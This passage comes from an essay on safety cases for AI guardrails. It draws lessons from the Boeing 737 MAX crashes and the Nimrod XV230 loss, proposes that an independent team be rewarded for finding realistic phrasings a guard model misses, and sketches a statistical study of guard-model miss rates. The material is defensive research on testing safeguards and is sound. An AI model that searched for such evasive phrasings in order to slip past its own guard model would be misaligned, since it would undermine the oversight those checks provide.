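The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show a limit of using the development record as evidence of safety. As its requirements specified, the flight-control software pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor, which was faulty. Arguably, the software process worked and the mistake lay in the earlier system design. But guardrail developers often write the system requirements themselves, so they cannot count on anyone else to catch such a mistake.

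Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because an engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe.

The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 is the best-known example. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the fire hazard but did not. The people who prepared it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for many years.

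The assistant's safety case could fail in the same way. The team has 5,990 successful tests and wants to release the product, so it may accept the fifth claim after a brief look at the recorded requests. One precaution is to have a second group try to disprove that claim, and to reward it for each realistic phrasing it finds that the guard model misses. DO-178C's requirement for independent verification serves a similar purpose, and a team can apply it to a safety case as well as to code.

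Guardrails could also provide some of the evidence that Graydon and Holloway found missing. Flight software fails too rarely for researchers to compare development methods by counting failures, but a guard model that misses 1% of hazardous requests fails often enough. Researchers could compare guard models built with a reviewed policy and independent labelling against models built without them. With about 2,300 hazardous requests for each model, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 1% and 2%. Several teams would have to use each method, because with only one team per method, the difference might come from the engineers.
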